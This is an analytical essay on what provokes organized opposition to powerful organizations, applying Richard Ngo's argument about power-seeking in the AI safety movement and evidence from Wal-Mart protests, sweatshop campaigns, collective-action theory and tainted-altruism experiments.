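# What provokes societies to organize against powerful AI developers and advocacy movements

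## The claim that seeking power provokes resistance

Organizations that acquire power over other people sometimes meet organized resistance. Residents fight their building plans, customers boycott them, legislators write laws against them, competitors form coalitions to contain them, and governments occasionally ban them. Many organizations with as much money and reach meet little resistance. Scholars of antitrust, philanthropy, protest and international relations have each tried to explain this difference for the targets they study. The explanation now matters a good deal to the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and to the movement that wants to make the technology safe.

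Amazon and Google, both very large companies, announced expansions in New York City in late 2018 and had opposite receptions. Amazon chose a site in Queens for half of its second headquarters and promised 25,000 jobs there in exchange for nearly $3 billion in subsidies (Triomphe, *Amazon drops New York headquarters plan amid protests*, 2019). Opponents went door to door warning of rent increases and displacement, and Amazon gave up the plan in February 2019 (Los Angeles Times, *Amazon cancels plan for New York headquarters after local backlash*, 2019). Google said in December 2018 that it would spend $1 billion on new space in the city and more than double its local workforce of over 7,000. Axios' *Amazon's HQ2 decision starts local firestorms* (2018) found no backlash against Google. Size alone cannot explain the difference. Google took no tax breaks, and Amazon had bargained with officials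 in secret after making cities compete publicly for its favor, a style that Axios' *How Amazon's New York playbook backfired* (2019) likened to arms-control diplomacy. A single pair of cases is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered most.

Movements also differ in how much opposition they meet. The American campaigns against drunk driving and gun violence both asked the state to restrict what individuals may do in order to save lives, and both relied on small numbers of committed citizens. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in August 1980, a few months after a driver with several drunk-driving convictions killed her daughter. According to The Communication Initiative, the cause did not seem politically important at the time, but politicians found it expedient to support because it was unlikely to meet opposition. Drunk drivers had no association to represent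 them, whereas gun control groups faced the National Rifle Association and its allies. Goss, a political scientist, credits them with millions of dues-paying members, compared with followings in the tens of thousands for gun control groups.

### The AI labs and the AI safety movement

"AI lab" usually means a company that develops the most capable AI models. The leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI safety movement consists of researchers, funders and advocacy groups that work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Much of its money has come through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

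The safety movement has few people and a lot of money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research, up from 400 in total in 2022. The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, reported its AI safety grants in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Most of the people these grants support do research or policy work. Others protest in the street, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes some distance between the technical insiders and groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems.

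### Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo's short essay *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024) is the best-known statement of the idea that the AI safety movement provokes some of its own opposition. Ngo wrote it for fellow members of the movement while employed at OpenAI, and described it as constructive criticism.

Ngo calls a group structurally power-seeking if it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power." This definition doesn't depend on motive. Ngo says that people in AI safety need not be selfish or power-hungry, and that their strategies may well be right. His examples come from the AI safety movement, which tries to raise a lot of money, gain influence inside governments and companies, and shape the values that AI systems will have. It also favors people who worry about AI risk when it gives out jobs and grants, tries to keep some research and some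 model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from being published, and recruits high school and college students.

Ngo concedes that every effective group does some of this, but he thinks the safety movement does more of it than most other advocacy groups, for three reasons. Its members tend to judge actions by their consequences, and anyone who reasons backwards from a desired result will soon notice that power would help. They also feel unusual urgency, and many expect the rest of the world to act too late, so they feel responsible for having a central plan. Finally, the movement concentrates on elites with similar motives, partly because it is younger than movements like environmentalism, partly because the risks are abstract, and partly because its founders set the pattern.

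Ngo writes that the world has strong "defense mechanisms" against attempts to gain power, and that people who make such attempts should expect a backlash. He lists the opposition the safety movement had already met by 2024: public criticism of labs for withholding their models, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, journalism that treated AI safety as something like a conspiracy, objections from AI ethics researchers about whose values the machines would serve, and an accelerationist movement, which wants faster AI progress, organized around openly released models. Ngo presents all of these as reactions to the movement's own conduct, though people dispute who started the conflict.

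On this view, good intentions offer little protection, because the defenses often operate "regardless of stated motivations." A public-spirited group and a self-serving one will both raise money, place allies in government and explain that they do it for the common good. Because both would nearly always offer this explanation, an observer learns almost nothing from it about which kind of group this is. The observer can see, however, how much power the group would hold if it turned out to be self-serving. Ngo therefore considers it a sensible habit to judge a proposal by its effect on the balance of power, since people so often invent arguments afterwards to justify taking more power.

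Finally, the essay forecasts that as AI grows more important, control over it will become more valuable, and people who are very good at winning power struggles will join in. Strategies that depend on gaining power will then become riskier, with larger possible gains and losses. Ngo adds that a group can get caught in a cycle in which its attempt at control backfires, the setback makes its members more anxious, and they seek still more control. He suggests putting more weight on legitimacy and on the general competence of decision-makers, but he does not say that groups should avoid a backlash whatever the consequences. In his opinion, bad publicity is easy to overrate, and avoiding it is often worse than enduring it.

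### Objections from readers

The definition drew the sharpest criticism. One commenter gave the example of Alice, who goes to networking events hoping to get a job in housing policy. Alice is trying to gain influence, the commenter argued, but nobody would resent her for it, and most people would find it odd to call her power-seeking. The commenter suspected Ngo of switching between a strong claim, that gaining influence of any kind provokes defensive reactions, and a weaker one, that certain ways of seeking influence have social downsides that activists underestimate.

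Ngo compared the example to the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. He said that one event doesn't make a pattern, but taking every chance to pitch oneself to the most powerful people one can find does, and that AI safety shows this pattern more strongly than other communities do. He also rejected the more modest version of the claim that the reader offered. He argued that the trouble comes from gaining power in general, and that people who think they can avoid it by being cleverer are mostly fooling themselves. He made an exception for individuals, for whom avoiding it is often a matter of skill.

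This reply makes the argument clearer but harder to check. Ngo claims that one community seeks power more than others, but he gives examples only from that community. Environmental groups also raise money and try to win over officials. Without some measure of how much each group does this, the reader has to rely on his judgment that they differ, which is informed but comes from a single insider.

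Another commenter asked for examples just outside the boundary and suggested refining the claim to say that power arouses suspicion when its holder could use it for any purpose. This seems to me a useful answer to charges of vagueness.

People fear power that can serve any goal more than power that is useful for only one. A group that can only test models for dangerous flaws should worry others less than an equally powerful group with money it can spend on anything, but Ngo's definition does not distinguish between the two.

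Several readers objected to the word "community," pointing out that the movement contains factions that dislike one another. One said he had worked to get the EA community shut down. Ngo compared this objection to an Episcopalian telling a townsman of another faith that he has no common cause with the Baptists. Outsiders decide whether to resist, and they see smaller differences between the factions than members do.

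A reader who later reviewed *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* raised a more damaging objection. This reader accepted Ngo's facts but gave the essay a score of zero, arguing that American politics would polarize around AI safety as soon as the subject became prominent, however modestly its advocates behaved. On this view, attention causes the resistance that Ngo attributes to power-seeking. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a group that becomes famous without gaining much power, and about one that gains power quietly.

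Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the essay. The company was seeking far more money and influence than any safety charity, which made him an awkward critic of the charities' ambitions. He disclosed the job, and according to the podcast Manifold, he has since resigned and become an independent researcher. In the essay, he agrees that the labs are strongly power-seeking and calls this a big reason for public hostility towards them. He concentrated on the safety movement partly because he considered the companies' power-seeking mostly "priced in."

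The phrase comes from finance, where a share price already reflects widely known bad news. If the comparison holds, the public expects companies to take what they can, and reacts more strongly when a group that claims to act for humanity appears to do the same. This is hard to reconcile with Ngo's claim that gaining power is itself the trigger, because it makes the reaction depend on what people expected. The companies and the movement also overlap. Ngo noted in 2024 that safety advocates had helped to found three leading labs. In *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay, he also argued that safety researchers had helped those labs to advance "under the banner of safety," for instance by developing the training on human feedback used in ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, thinks the technique mattered little to ChatGPT's effect.

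### Disapproval, mobilization and outcome

Ngo's list of backlashes does not distinguish between disapproval, mobilization and outcomes, which need separate explanations. Disapproval is an opinion and requires no action. Mobilization means that people or institutions jointly use money, time or authority to stop or constrain a target. The outcome is what then happens to the target, which may withdraw, pay, change course or carry on as before. Most items on Ngo's list are criticism, only the accelerationist movement is plainly mobilization, and he says little about outcomes.

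A minority can mobilize against a project that most people support, as happened with Amazon's plans in Queens. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 57% of New York City voters approved of the project and 26% disapproved, although they were more divided over the tax incentives. Axios observed in December 2018 that the opponents had no legal authority to shut the project down and that governors and mayors supported it, but Amazon withdrew two months later.

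Gun control is the reverse case. The political scientist Kristin Goss writes in *Disarmed* that large majorities of Americans support stricter gun laws yet "have never mounted a true national movement" for them. She attributes this partly to a failure to find patrons who would fund one. In an interview with the Sanford School of Public Policy, she said the National Rifle Association's strength was only part of the explanation, comparing the contest to football, where a team may win often because it is good or because its opponents are weak. Similarly, a target's survival does not prove that people did not mind what it was doing.

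Opponents also differ in what they can do. Publics, meaning residents, customers, workers and voters, can march, boycott and vote. States can investigate, tax, prosecute and forbid. Rivals, whether competing firms or opposing movements, can pay for a long campaign and may gain directly from the target's defeat. Hojnacki (2004), in *The Structure of Opposition in Public Policy Debate*, argues that who opposes an advocate can matter as much as how many do. An advocate opposed only by other organizations may have an easier time than one opposed by the officials who will make the decision. The number of organizations involved can also be a poor measure of how intense a dispute is. Hojnacki found about 25 organizations active on abortion, and more than twice as many on tax cuts and on managed health care, though abortion is not a milder dispute than those. She also distinguishes active opposition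 from indifference, which can defeat a proposal even when no one organizes against it.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

People remember and write about major backlashes, but organizations that gain influence without meeting resistance leave much less of a record. Nearly all the famous targets of backlash were seeking power, but so were most of the organizations that nobody fought. Looking only at the famous targets therefore can't show whether seeking power provokes resistance.

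Testing whether seeking power provokes resistance requires counting the organizations that were left alone as well as those that were targeted. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 organizations seek power, and that 100 of the 1,000 face a serious campaign. If 90 of those 100 targets seek power, power-seeking looks decisive when only the targets are counted. But 10% of the power-seekers were targeted (90 of 900), and so were 10% of the others (10 of 100), so power-seeking made no difference in this example.

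Hojnacki draws on a representative sample, assembled by Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech, of issues that interested registered lobbyists in Washington. On most of these issues, few groups took part and the conflict stayed contained. Because the sample consists of issues rather than organizations, it can't show how likely a powerful company or movement is to face a campaign. Issues with few participants may also involve many obstacles. Even so, the findings suggest that a great deal of influence-seeking passes without a public fight, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Ngo's claim.

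Knowing what happened to an organization can also bias how writers describe it. If it met a backlash, they can easily call its earlier behavior grasping, while calling the same behavior good management in an organization that met none. To test the claim fairly, writers would have to rate how much power each organization sought before looking at what happened to it.

Grants from Coefficient Giving, the AI safety movement's largest funder, allow a comparison of this kind. Besides funding AI work, it has pledged $1 billion to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money to global health programs. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes the pledge. GiveWell expects its total grants for the year to approach or pass $1 billion. It has critics, but no political campaign on the scale of the one against AI safety has formed to stop it. The donor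 is the same and the sums are similar, but the two kinds of grants differ in how the money is used and who might lose by it.

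## How dislike turns into organized opposition

Ngo argues that people dislike domination and that this dislike leads them to resist. Anthropologists have found a good deal of support for the first claim. The second holds only under certain conditions, which economists and sociologists have spent decades trying to identify.

### Resistance in small societies

The African great apes live in marked hierarchies, and so do people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states. But in many independent communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people, the adult men live more or less as political equals, and leaders have little authority. Anthropologists used to explain this mainly by unplanned circumstances. For example, nomads can't accumulate much property, and it is hard for anyone to gain lasting control where people keep moving between bands.

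The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* that people in egalitarian societies keep themselves equal on purpose. Foragers, gardeners and herders all do this in very different surroundings, so no single feature of the environment can explain it. They all live in small groups and consider bossiness morally wrong. On Boehm's account, these societies still have a hierarchy, which he called a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers act together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

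Followers usually begin with criticism, ridicule or disobedience. If these fail, they may remove a leader or, as a last resort, kill him. In parts of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, Aboriginal communities killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, another Australian people, handed over a man who was "very quarrelsome and strong in magic" to a vengeance party of outsiders. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders, and the !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men.

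Other anthropologists have given reasons to doubt parts of this picture, including whether such practices are always intentional. The Gebusi of New Guinea killed people they considered sorcerers, who also tended to seem unusually aggressive to them. Bruce Knauft, who studied the Gebusi, did not think they were consciously targeting aggressive people, so Boehm left this case and similar ones out of his count. A practice can evidently keep people equal without anyone intending it to. The older explanations may also be partly right. Boehm agreed that unplanned circumstances could have powerful effects, though he thought none of them provided a general theory.

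Boehm's cases also may not generalize far. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) emphasizes that egalitarian societies differ a great deal, and borrows a distinction between "strong" and "weak" egalitarianism from the anthropologist Susan Kent. Research on these differences has undermined the older practice of treating modern foragers as a single model of prehistoric life, so inferring a universal human instinct from Boehm's cases is risky. His examples also show that communities sometimes kill bullies, but not how many bullies went unpunished.

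Even in these societies, resistance depended on how dangerous it was. Boehm observed that a whole community can easily kill a leader who has no bodyguards or loyal police, if the society does not feud. Where clans avenge their dead, killing a bully can lead to more killing unless his own clan kills him. Most people who resent a large company or a government are in a worse position than a !Kung band, because their target is well protected and they don't know one another.

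Strangers often fail to resist even an obvious injustice. In an experiment published in 1982, William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina paid 33 groups to discuss "community standards" on video. The organizers told them that an oil company was taking a gas station from its owner because of his morals. The man in charge pressed the participants increasingly hard to make statements that would help the company in court. Slightly fewer than half resisted. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, the sociologist Doug McAdam attributes much of the participants' difficulty in resisting to their lack of a shared identity before the session.

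### The collective action problem

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why people with a common grievance so often do nothing about it. When a campaign succeeds, everyone in the affected group benefits, including those who did not help, so each member does best if the others do the work. In a large group, one person's contribution also makes almost no difference to the result, so a rational member who wants the campaign to succeed may still contribute nothing.

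Suppose one policy costs a million residents $10 each, and another costs ten firms $1 million each, so each policy does $10 million of harm in total. Suppose also that a $500,000 campaign would be certain to stop either one.

| | A million residents | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to each member | $10 | $1 million |
| Total harm | $10 million | $10 million |
| Equal share of the campaign's cost | $0.50 | $50,000 |
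| Net gain to each if all pay their share | $9.50 | $950,000 |
| Result for one member who pays for everything | loses $499,990 | gains $500,000 |

Every resident would come out ahead if all of them paid 50 cents. But a resident who keeps the 50 cents loses nothing, because one contribution won't decide whether the campaign succeeds. Collecting the money is also expensive. If it costs $1 to send each letter, and one in a hundred residents replies with $10, organizers who write to a million residents spend $1 million to raise $100,000. Most residents would also value the hour they'd spend at a public hearing at more than the $10 they hope to save.

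The ten firms can arrange everything in a few phone calls, and they will notice if one of them doesn't pay. Any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign alone. Even with only a 30% chance of success, the campaign would be worth $300,000 to each firm. No firm would then pay the full $500,000 alone, but two could split the bill, each paying $250,000 for an expected saving of $300,000.

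An organization can take a large sum from the public without meeting organized opposition, then face a well-funded campaign for taking the same sum from a few companies. Similarly, an AI lab could slightly reduce the privacy of millions of users and meet little organized resistance, while one that destroyed the business of ten publishers could face such a campaign. An organization's power, or even the total harm it does, is a poor guide to how much opposition it will meet unless one also knows how the harm is distributed.

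Olson's argument explains inaction better than it explains protest, since people sometimes join campaigns they have no financial reason to join. *Trouble in Store* (Ingram, Yue and Rao, 2010) quotes a resident of Newport News, Virginia, whose neighbors had just persuaded Wal-Mart to withdraw a proposed store: "you have to fight even if you don't win." People are also more willing to take part when others do, because they gain the other participants' approval and run less risk in a larger crowd.

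This dependence on other people makes opposition hard to predict. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated the point in 1978 with a hypothetical crowd of 100 people. One person will riot whatever the others do, a second will riot once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the second person instead needed to see two rioters, the first would riot alone. The two crowds have almost the same opinions, but an observer who judged them by their behavior would think only the first crowd was angry.

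### What makes organizing easier

Ingram and colleagues use a formula from Daniel Diermeier and Jan Van Mieghem that helps sort the possible remedies. Collective action occurs when b > kc, where b is the benefit of success, k is the number of participants needed, and c is the cost to each of them. Existing organizations and money mostly lower the cost of taking part. A sudden shock can raise people's estimate of the benefit, and an ally in office may reduce the number of participants needed.

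Existing organizations help opposition form because they have leaders, a place to meet, and members who trust one another. During the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, Black ministers told their congregations that Christian duty now included staying off the segregated buses. McAdam credits much of the boycott's immediate success to this endorsement, but he warns that such endorsements aren't automatic. Before the civil rights movement, many observers considered the Black church a conservative institution, and conservative clergy continued to obstruct organizers in Mississippi. Someone has to persuade an organization to take up a new cause, and McAdam suspects that person's status matters more than the message.

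Shared identity has a similar effect. In a related study of Wal-Mart, *Activists, categories, and markets*, Rao, Yue and Ingram (2010) found significantly more protest in racially homogeneous communities. This held after they accounted for local pride, which they estimated from a town's distance to historical monuments.

Money matters partly because protest takes time that poor people may not be able to spare. The textbook chapter *Macromobilization* summarizes a study of protest by African Americans from 1948 to 1997, which found that protest was common when unemployment was low or moderate and less common when it was very high. If grievances alone produced protest, it should have been most common when unemployment was highest. A wealthy patron can make up for what a movement's members lack, but the gun control movement failed to find one.

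A sudden shock can lead people to organize against a risk they had tolerated for years. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The sociologist Edward Walsh studied the protests that followed in nearby communities, and in 1981 he introduced the term "suddenly imposed grievances" for what had happened to them. The accident changed the grievances of everyone nearby at once, whereas many sociologists at the time assumed that grievances were always plentiful and that only resources varied. This sudden change spared organizers much of the work of convincing people that there was a problem. New policies can have the same effect. When Boston began busing students to integrate its schools in 1974, a movement of white residents formed to oppose it.

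When an organization's power grows slowly, nobody can say on which day it became too powerful, so critics often have to wait for a scandal, a price increase or a building plan to give people a reason to act at the same time.

### Political openings and allies

Political openings are changes, such as scandals, elections, and splits among the people in power, that make opposition more likely to succeed. Peter Eisinger developed the idea in 1973 to explain why some American cities had riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s and others did not. According to *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004), he found that riots were most likely in cities that were partly open to citizens' demands. Very open cities gave people easier ways to be heard, and very closed ones discouraged or repressed dissent. If this is right, a lack of protest against a powerful organization can mean either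 that people have better ways to influence it or that they see no hope of doing so.

The civil rights movement is the best-studied example. McAdam's 1982 history, which Meyer summarizes, starts well before the famous protests. The Southern cotton economy collapsed, many African Americans moved to Northern cities where politicians wanted their votes, and the number of lynchings fell. These changes made organizing less dangerous and more likely to work. In 1954, the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in Brown v. Board of Education, which gave activists official support and an occasion to recruit. White supremacy in the South had not become more oppressive over these decades, so growing oppression can't explain the movement's timing.

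Politicians sometimes help create a movement for their own reasons. After narrowly winning the presidency in 1960, John F. Kennedy courted women's votes by setting up a commission on the status of women. According to *Macromobilization*, the federal commission and the 50 state commissions that followed documented discrimination, raised expectations that the government would act, and brought together many of the women who later built the movement of the 1970s.

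A hostile government can also stimulate protest. Ronald Reagan took office speaking openly about fighting and winning nuclear wars, and at the height of the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, more than a million people marched in New York. *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (Meyer and Minkoff, 2004) reports that American antinuclear activists have mobilized best when policy was most hostile to them, which is also when they were least likely to change it.

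If friendly and hostile governments can both count as political openings, a historian can find one before almost any protest, which makes the theory easy to abuse. Meyer and Minkoff note that scholars have proposed anywhere from one to five components of political opportunity and often use the same words for different things. According to Meyer, the relatively few studies that compared the theory with other explanations got mixed results. Openings probably do matter, but explanations based on them are convincing only if researchers specify in advance what counts as an opening and which outcome it should affect.

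### How often opposition forms

McAdam complains that his own field, too, has learned too much from famous cases. He and Hilary Boudet tried to correct this in *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012). They chose 20 communities where companies had proposed major energy projects, rather than starting with protests. The federal government considered all of the projects environmentally risky enough to require a formal review, so residents had official grounds for concern.

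One of the 20 communities developed an opposition movement, and it was brief and tame. The researchers counted 28 protests, 24 of them there, with no arrests, injuries or property damage. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a welcome source of jobs and economic growth. McAdam concluded that an objective threat is not enough to start a movement, and that people first have to agree that something threatens them.

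Twenty communities are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they were a random sample of all such places, one in 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. Even at 25%, most risky projects would have no movement against them.

Wal-Mart met opposition much more often. Ingram and colleagues used lists of store openings, newspaper databases and activists' websites to identify 1,599 proposals for new Wal-Mart stores in the United States between 1998 and 2005. They found protests against 563 of the proposals, or 35%. Wal-Mart opened 1,040 of the proposed stores. It opened only 35% of those that drew protests, which implies that it opened about 81% of the rest.

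Protesters may have been more active where they expected to win, which would exaggerate their effect. After adjusting for many local characteristics, including income, region and politics, Ingram and colleagues estimated that a protest reduced a store's chance of opening by 64%. If an organization such as a church, union or citizens' group led the protest, the chance fell by a further 23%.

The 35% figure may be somewhat too high. Much of the information on protests came from Sprawl-Busters, a group that campaigns against large stores. Ingram and colleagues could not confirm about 10% of the incidents it reported, although leaving these out did not change their main results. The data would also miss any proposal that Wal-Mart dropped before a newspaper or activist mentioned it, which would make protest look more common than it was.

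Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what they counted. McAdam looked for movements, which he defined as relying at least partly on unconventional tactics. Ingram and colleagues recorded a protest if people encouraged a public hearing, collected signatures for a referendum, demanded a traffic study or filed a lawsuit. Low-level mobilization of this kind against a visible local project is therefore fairly common, while sustained movements are rare.

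Another advantage of the Wal-Mart study is that every proposal came from the same company. Wal-Mart's fame, treatment of workers and national market power varied little between towns, so they can't explain much of why some towns fought it and others did not. Protest was more likely in places with more Democratic voters and college graduates, and in places that already had activist organizations. However, the study did not compare Wal-Mart with a smaller chain, so it can't show whether Wal-Mart's size raised the overall rate of protest.

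Even with all this information, the researchers could barely predict where protests would occur. Their statistical model was right 70% of the time, while guessing "no protest" every time would have been right about 65% of the time. The model correctly identified only 192 of the 563 protests. The researchers tried dozens of variables, and the predictions did not improve noticeably from one year to the next.

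Ingram and colleagues think that Wal-Mart couldn't predict protests either and learned where they would happen by proposing stores. Preparing a proposal cost about $150,000, compared with more than $10 million for a store, so the company could propose many stores and abandon those that people fought. The researchers contrast this with theories in which both sides know who would win, so the likely loser would give in early and protests would rarely happen. They also suggest that quick withdrawals kept local opponents from uniting into a national movement. The national press reported only 13 of the withdrawals, about 2% of the total.

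These studies are hard to reconcile with the idea that power automatically provokes resistance. About two thirds of the Wal-Mart proposals, and 19 of the 20 energy projects, went ahead or failed without the kind of opposition the researchers were looking for, even though the companies were proposing visible changes to people's towns. The results are consistent with a weaker version of Ngo's claim, that power makes opposition more likely, but neither study tests it because neither compares powerful organizations with weak ones.

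Another, simpler reason nearly every powerful organization has organized enemies is that large organizations do more things in more places, so they should expect more opposition even if nobody minds their size. Suppose each new project has a 35% chance of drawing a protest, whoever proposes it. A company with one project will probably avoid protests, but a company with ten separate projects has only about a 1% chance of avoiding them altogether. Even with a 5% chance per project, a company with 20 projects would have about a 64% chance of drawing at least one protest.

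## Size, fame and broken promises

The Wal-Mart study followed one company through many towns. To find out which features of a company attract opponents, researchers need to compare many companies that are open to the same accusation, only some of which activists attack. The American campaign against sweatshops in the 1990s comes close to this. Clothing and shoe companies bought from factories with low pay, forced overtime and dangerous conditions. Activists made Nike's name almost synonymous with these abuses and also pursued The Gap and Phillips-Van Heusen, but they left Abercrombie and Fitch virtually untouched.

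### How activists choose among similar companies

The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child tried to explain these choices by studying 151 large US clothing, textile and footwear companies from 1993 to 2000. Bartley said in Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) that critics could credibly have accused nearly all the industry's large firms of benefiting from sweatshops. The researchers collected 1,467 articles, mostly from two trade journals, and recorded every attempt by outside advocacy groups to change a company's labor practices, from leaflets and store protests to human rights lawsuits. General newspapers would have given a much thinner record, since in 1994 they reported on only a quarter of the companies that activists targeted.

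Activists targeted 40 of the 151 companies at least once, and 60% of those 40 in more than one year. Bartley and Child estimated how each feature of a company changed its odds of becoming a target in a given year, holding other features constant.

| Feature | Measure | Relation to the odds of becoming a target |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total assets | Larger companies had higher odds |
| Brand prominence | A place on *Advertising Age*'s lists of leading advertisers and successful brands | More than doubled |
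| Good business reputation | An above-average score in *Fortune*'s survey of executives and analysts | Nearly 2.5 times as high |
| Early reliance on foreign factories | At least half of production abroad early in the period | No overall effect |
| Charitable giving | A corporate foundation | No clear effect on its own |
| Recognition for responsibility | A listing in an index for socially responsible investors | No clear effect on its own |
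| Earlier campaigns | Activists had already targeted the company | Higher |

Multiplying a company's odds of becoming a target by 2.5 multiplies its probability by somewhat less. A 10% chance in a given year, for example, would rise to about 22%. The features also mattered more in combination, and a large company with a prominent brand, a good reputation, a foundation and a listing in the index was almost certain to become a major target.

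Activists scrutinized Liz Claiborne over its Central American suppliers but ignored Tultex, a little-known sportswear maker that had spent little on its brands and had no great standing in the business world. One of Tultex's contractors ran a dark, cramped factory in Aguascalientes, Mexico, where the wages, hours and recruitment of young women were much like those at a nearby factory that made jeans for Liz Claiborne.

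Bartley told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the pattern arises because naming and shaming works only on companies that are "shamable." An obscure company that has never promised to improve the world loses little from bad publicity. A famous one has paid for an image that activists can damage, so it has a reason to negotiate, and reporters will cover the dispute. Activists with a small budget can therefore achieve more by attacking the famous company, even if the obscure one treats workers just as badly. Brayden King, who studies activism against companies, told the same magazine that activists sometimes ignore the worst companies for this reason.

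It is less clear why size mattered separately from fame. Large buyers can dictate prices to their suppliers, so activists may reasonably hold them responsible for conditions in the factories. They also use more factories, so investigators are more likely to find an abuse in at least one. Bartley and Child controlled for brand and reputation, but they had no count of the abuses at each company's suppliers, so they couldn't separate activists' dislike of power from these explanations.

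Without such a count, they also couldn't rule out that the targets were worse than the companies that escaped, and Bartley suspected that some were. Companies such as Nike, which design and market goods but own no factories, were more likely to be targeted than any other type. Their advertising and reputations explained only part of the difference, and Bartley thought they put more pressure on their suppliers than other companies did.

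The study's evidence on who was behind the campaign is clearer. The campaign did not concentrate on companies that moved production abroad from unionized American factories, as would be expected if unions had been choosing targets to protect jobs. Some economists dismissed the campaign as protectionism because unions with jobs to lose helped pay for it, but a group with an interest in the outcome can evidently finance a movement without choosing its targets.

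Activists choose targets in a similar way when they only criticize companies, which takes much less effort than a campaign. *Private Politics Daily* (Breitinger and Bonardi, 2016) examined criticism of 451 multinational companies online and in the media between 2006 and 2009. Large, visible companies attracted more criticism, as did those selling food, clothing and other consumer goods and those in controversial industries such as tobacco and mining. So did companies based in countries with high living standards and levels of education. If activists were simply looking for the worst abuses, one would expect more criticism of companies from poorer countries with weak institutions.

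A good reputation can also protect a company for a while. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* studied boycotts of US companies from 1990 to 2005. When activists announced a boycott, a highly ranked reputation at first helped to shield the company's share price. But it also drew more national media coverage to the boycott, and continuing coverage pushed the price down further. Larger companies were more vulnerable to both media coverage and falls in share price.

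### Good works as a liability

In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) used data on corporate boycotts and found that companies that tried to build a responsible image were more likely to become targets, even though many companies publicize their good works partly to deter activists. They argue that a responsible image creates expectations, which make any conflicting conduct more noticeable, and that activists who want publicity for a cause prefer well-regarded targets.

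Sharon Gilad, who reviewed an earlier version of the study for the online law journal Jotwell, found the result troubling unless companies' announcements of good works are a poor guide to their behavior and activists can tell. A less flattering explanation, then, is that companies with something to hide talk more about their virtues, and activists boycott them for what they are hiding.

The timing of the announcements doesn't rule this out. King and McDonnell counted announcements made in the six months before a boycott, which excludes the extra good works companies publicize once a boycott has begun. But a company often knows about a problem months before the public does. If it responds by announcing a new charity program, the announcement will come before the boycott without having helped cause it.

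Bartley and Child's results fit this explanation slightly better. A corporate foundation takes years of spending, and outside analysts decide which companies enter an index for responsible investors. Neither having a foundation nor being listed in the index clearly raised a company's risk on its own. The announcements that King and McDonnell counted are cheaper, and companies can make them whenever they like. Inexpensive claims may attract activists where more expensive commitments don't, but the two studies cover different industries and kinds of protest, so the comparison is only suggestive. To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure conduct independently and compare companies that behaved equally badly but made different claims. Conduct does seem to matter for some kinds of opposition. Breitinger and Bonardi cite an analysis of 1,944 shareholder resolutions against 600 US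 companies in the 1990s, which found that companies with worse social records received more of them.

### Why professed ideals raise the penalty

Researchers can run experiments that hold conduct constant and change only what a person claims or appears to claim. The results help assess Ngo's remark that the AI companies' pursuit of power is mostly "priced in," which implies that people resent self-interest more in those who claim to serve others.

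Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, asked American adults to judge people who did some good for selfish reasons. In the first of four experiments, 162 participants read about a man who volunteered for several hours a week at a woman's workplace because he wanted her affection. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and another that she worked at a coffee shop. On a nine-point scale, the man's morality was rated 4.75 on average by the shelter group and 5.62 by the coffee shop group. But a third group, which read both stories, considered him about equally moral in each and thought his work at the shelter did more good.

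In another experiment, 93 people imagined hiring a promoter to raise money. One promoter charged a flat $10,000, while the other took a profit of 5% but could raise more. People who imagined running a charity gave up an average of $173,470 in extra funds before they would hire the profit-taker, compared with $59,090 for people who imagined running a corporation with the same sums at stake.

Newman and Cain's explanation is that people judge the two kinds of selfishness against different alternatives. When someone profits from charity, observers imagine the same good deed without the profit, but when someone is merely selfish, they don't consider that he could have been generous. To test this, the researchers described a store owner who spent millions on either a donation or advertising, in both cases to attract customers. The donor scored lower than the advertiser, 5.70 against 6.34. When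 the researchers reminded people of what the owner could have done instead, the donor scored higher, 6.53 against 5.49.

This experiment had only 145 participants, and the first difference was borderline statistically significant. In *The tainted altruism effect* (2022), Alcala, Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 501 people chosen to resemble the US population, and the difference more than doubled (5.28 against 6.76). Participants also considered the donor more deceptive than the advertiser, although he deceived nobody in the story.

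The effect was weaker for a real company. Newman and Cain's fourth experiment concerned Gap's (RED) products. Gap gave half of the profits to the fight against AIDS and malaria and kept the other half. People who read about both halves liked and trusted Gap less than people who read nothing about the campaign (5.16 versus 5.74), but considered it about equally moral (5.93 versus 5.86). Mentioning the profit canceled the moral credit that Gap would have earned for its donations.

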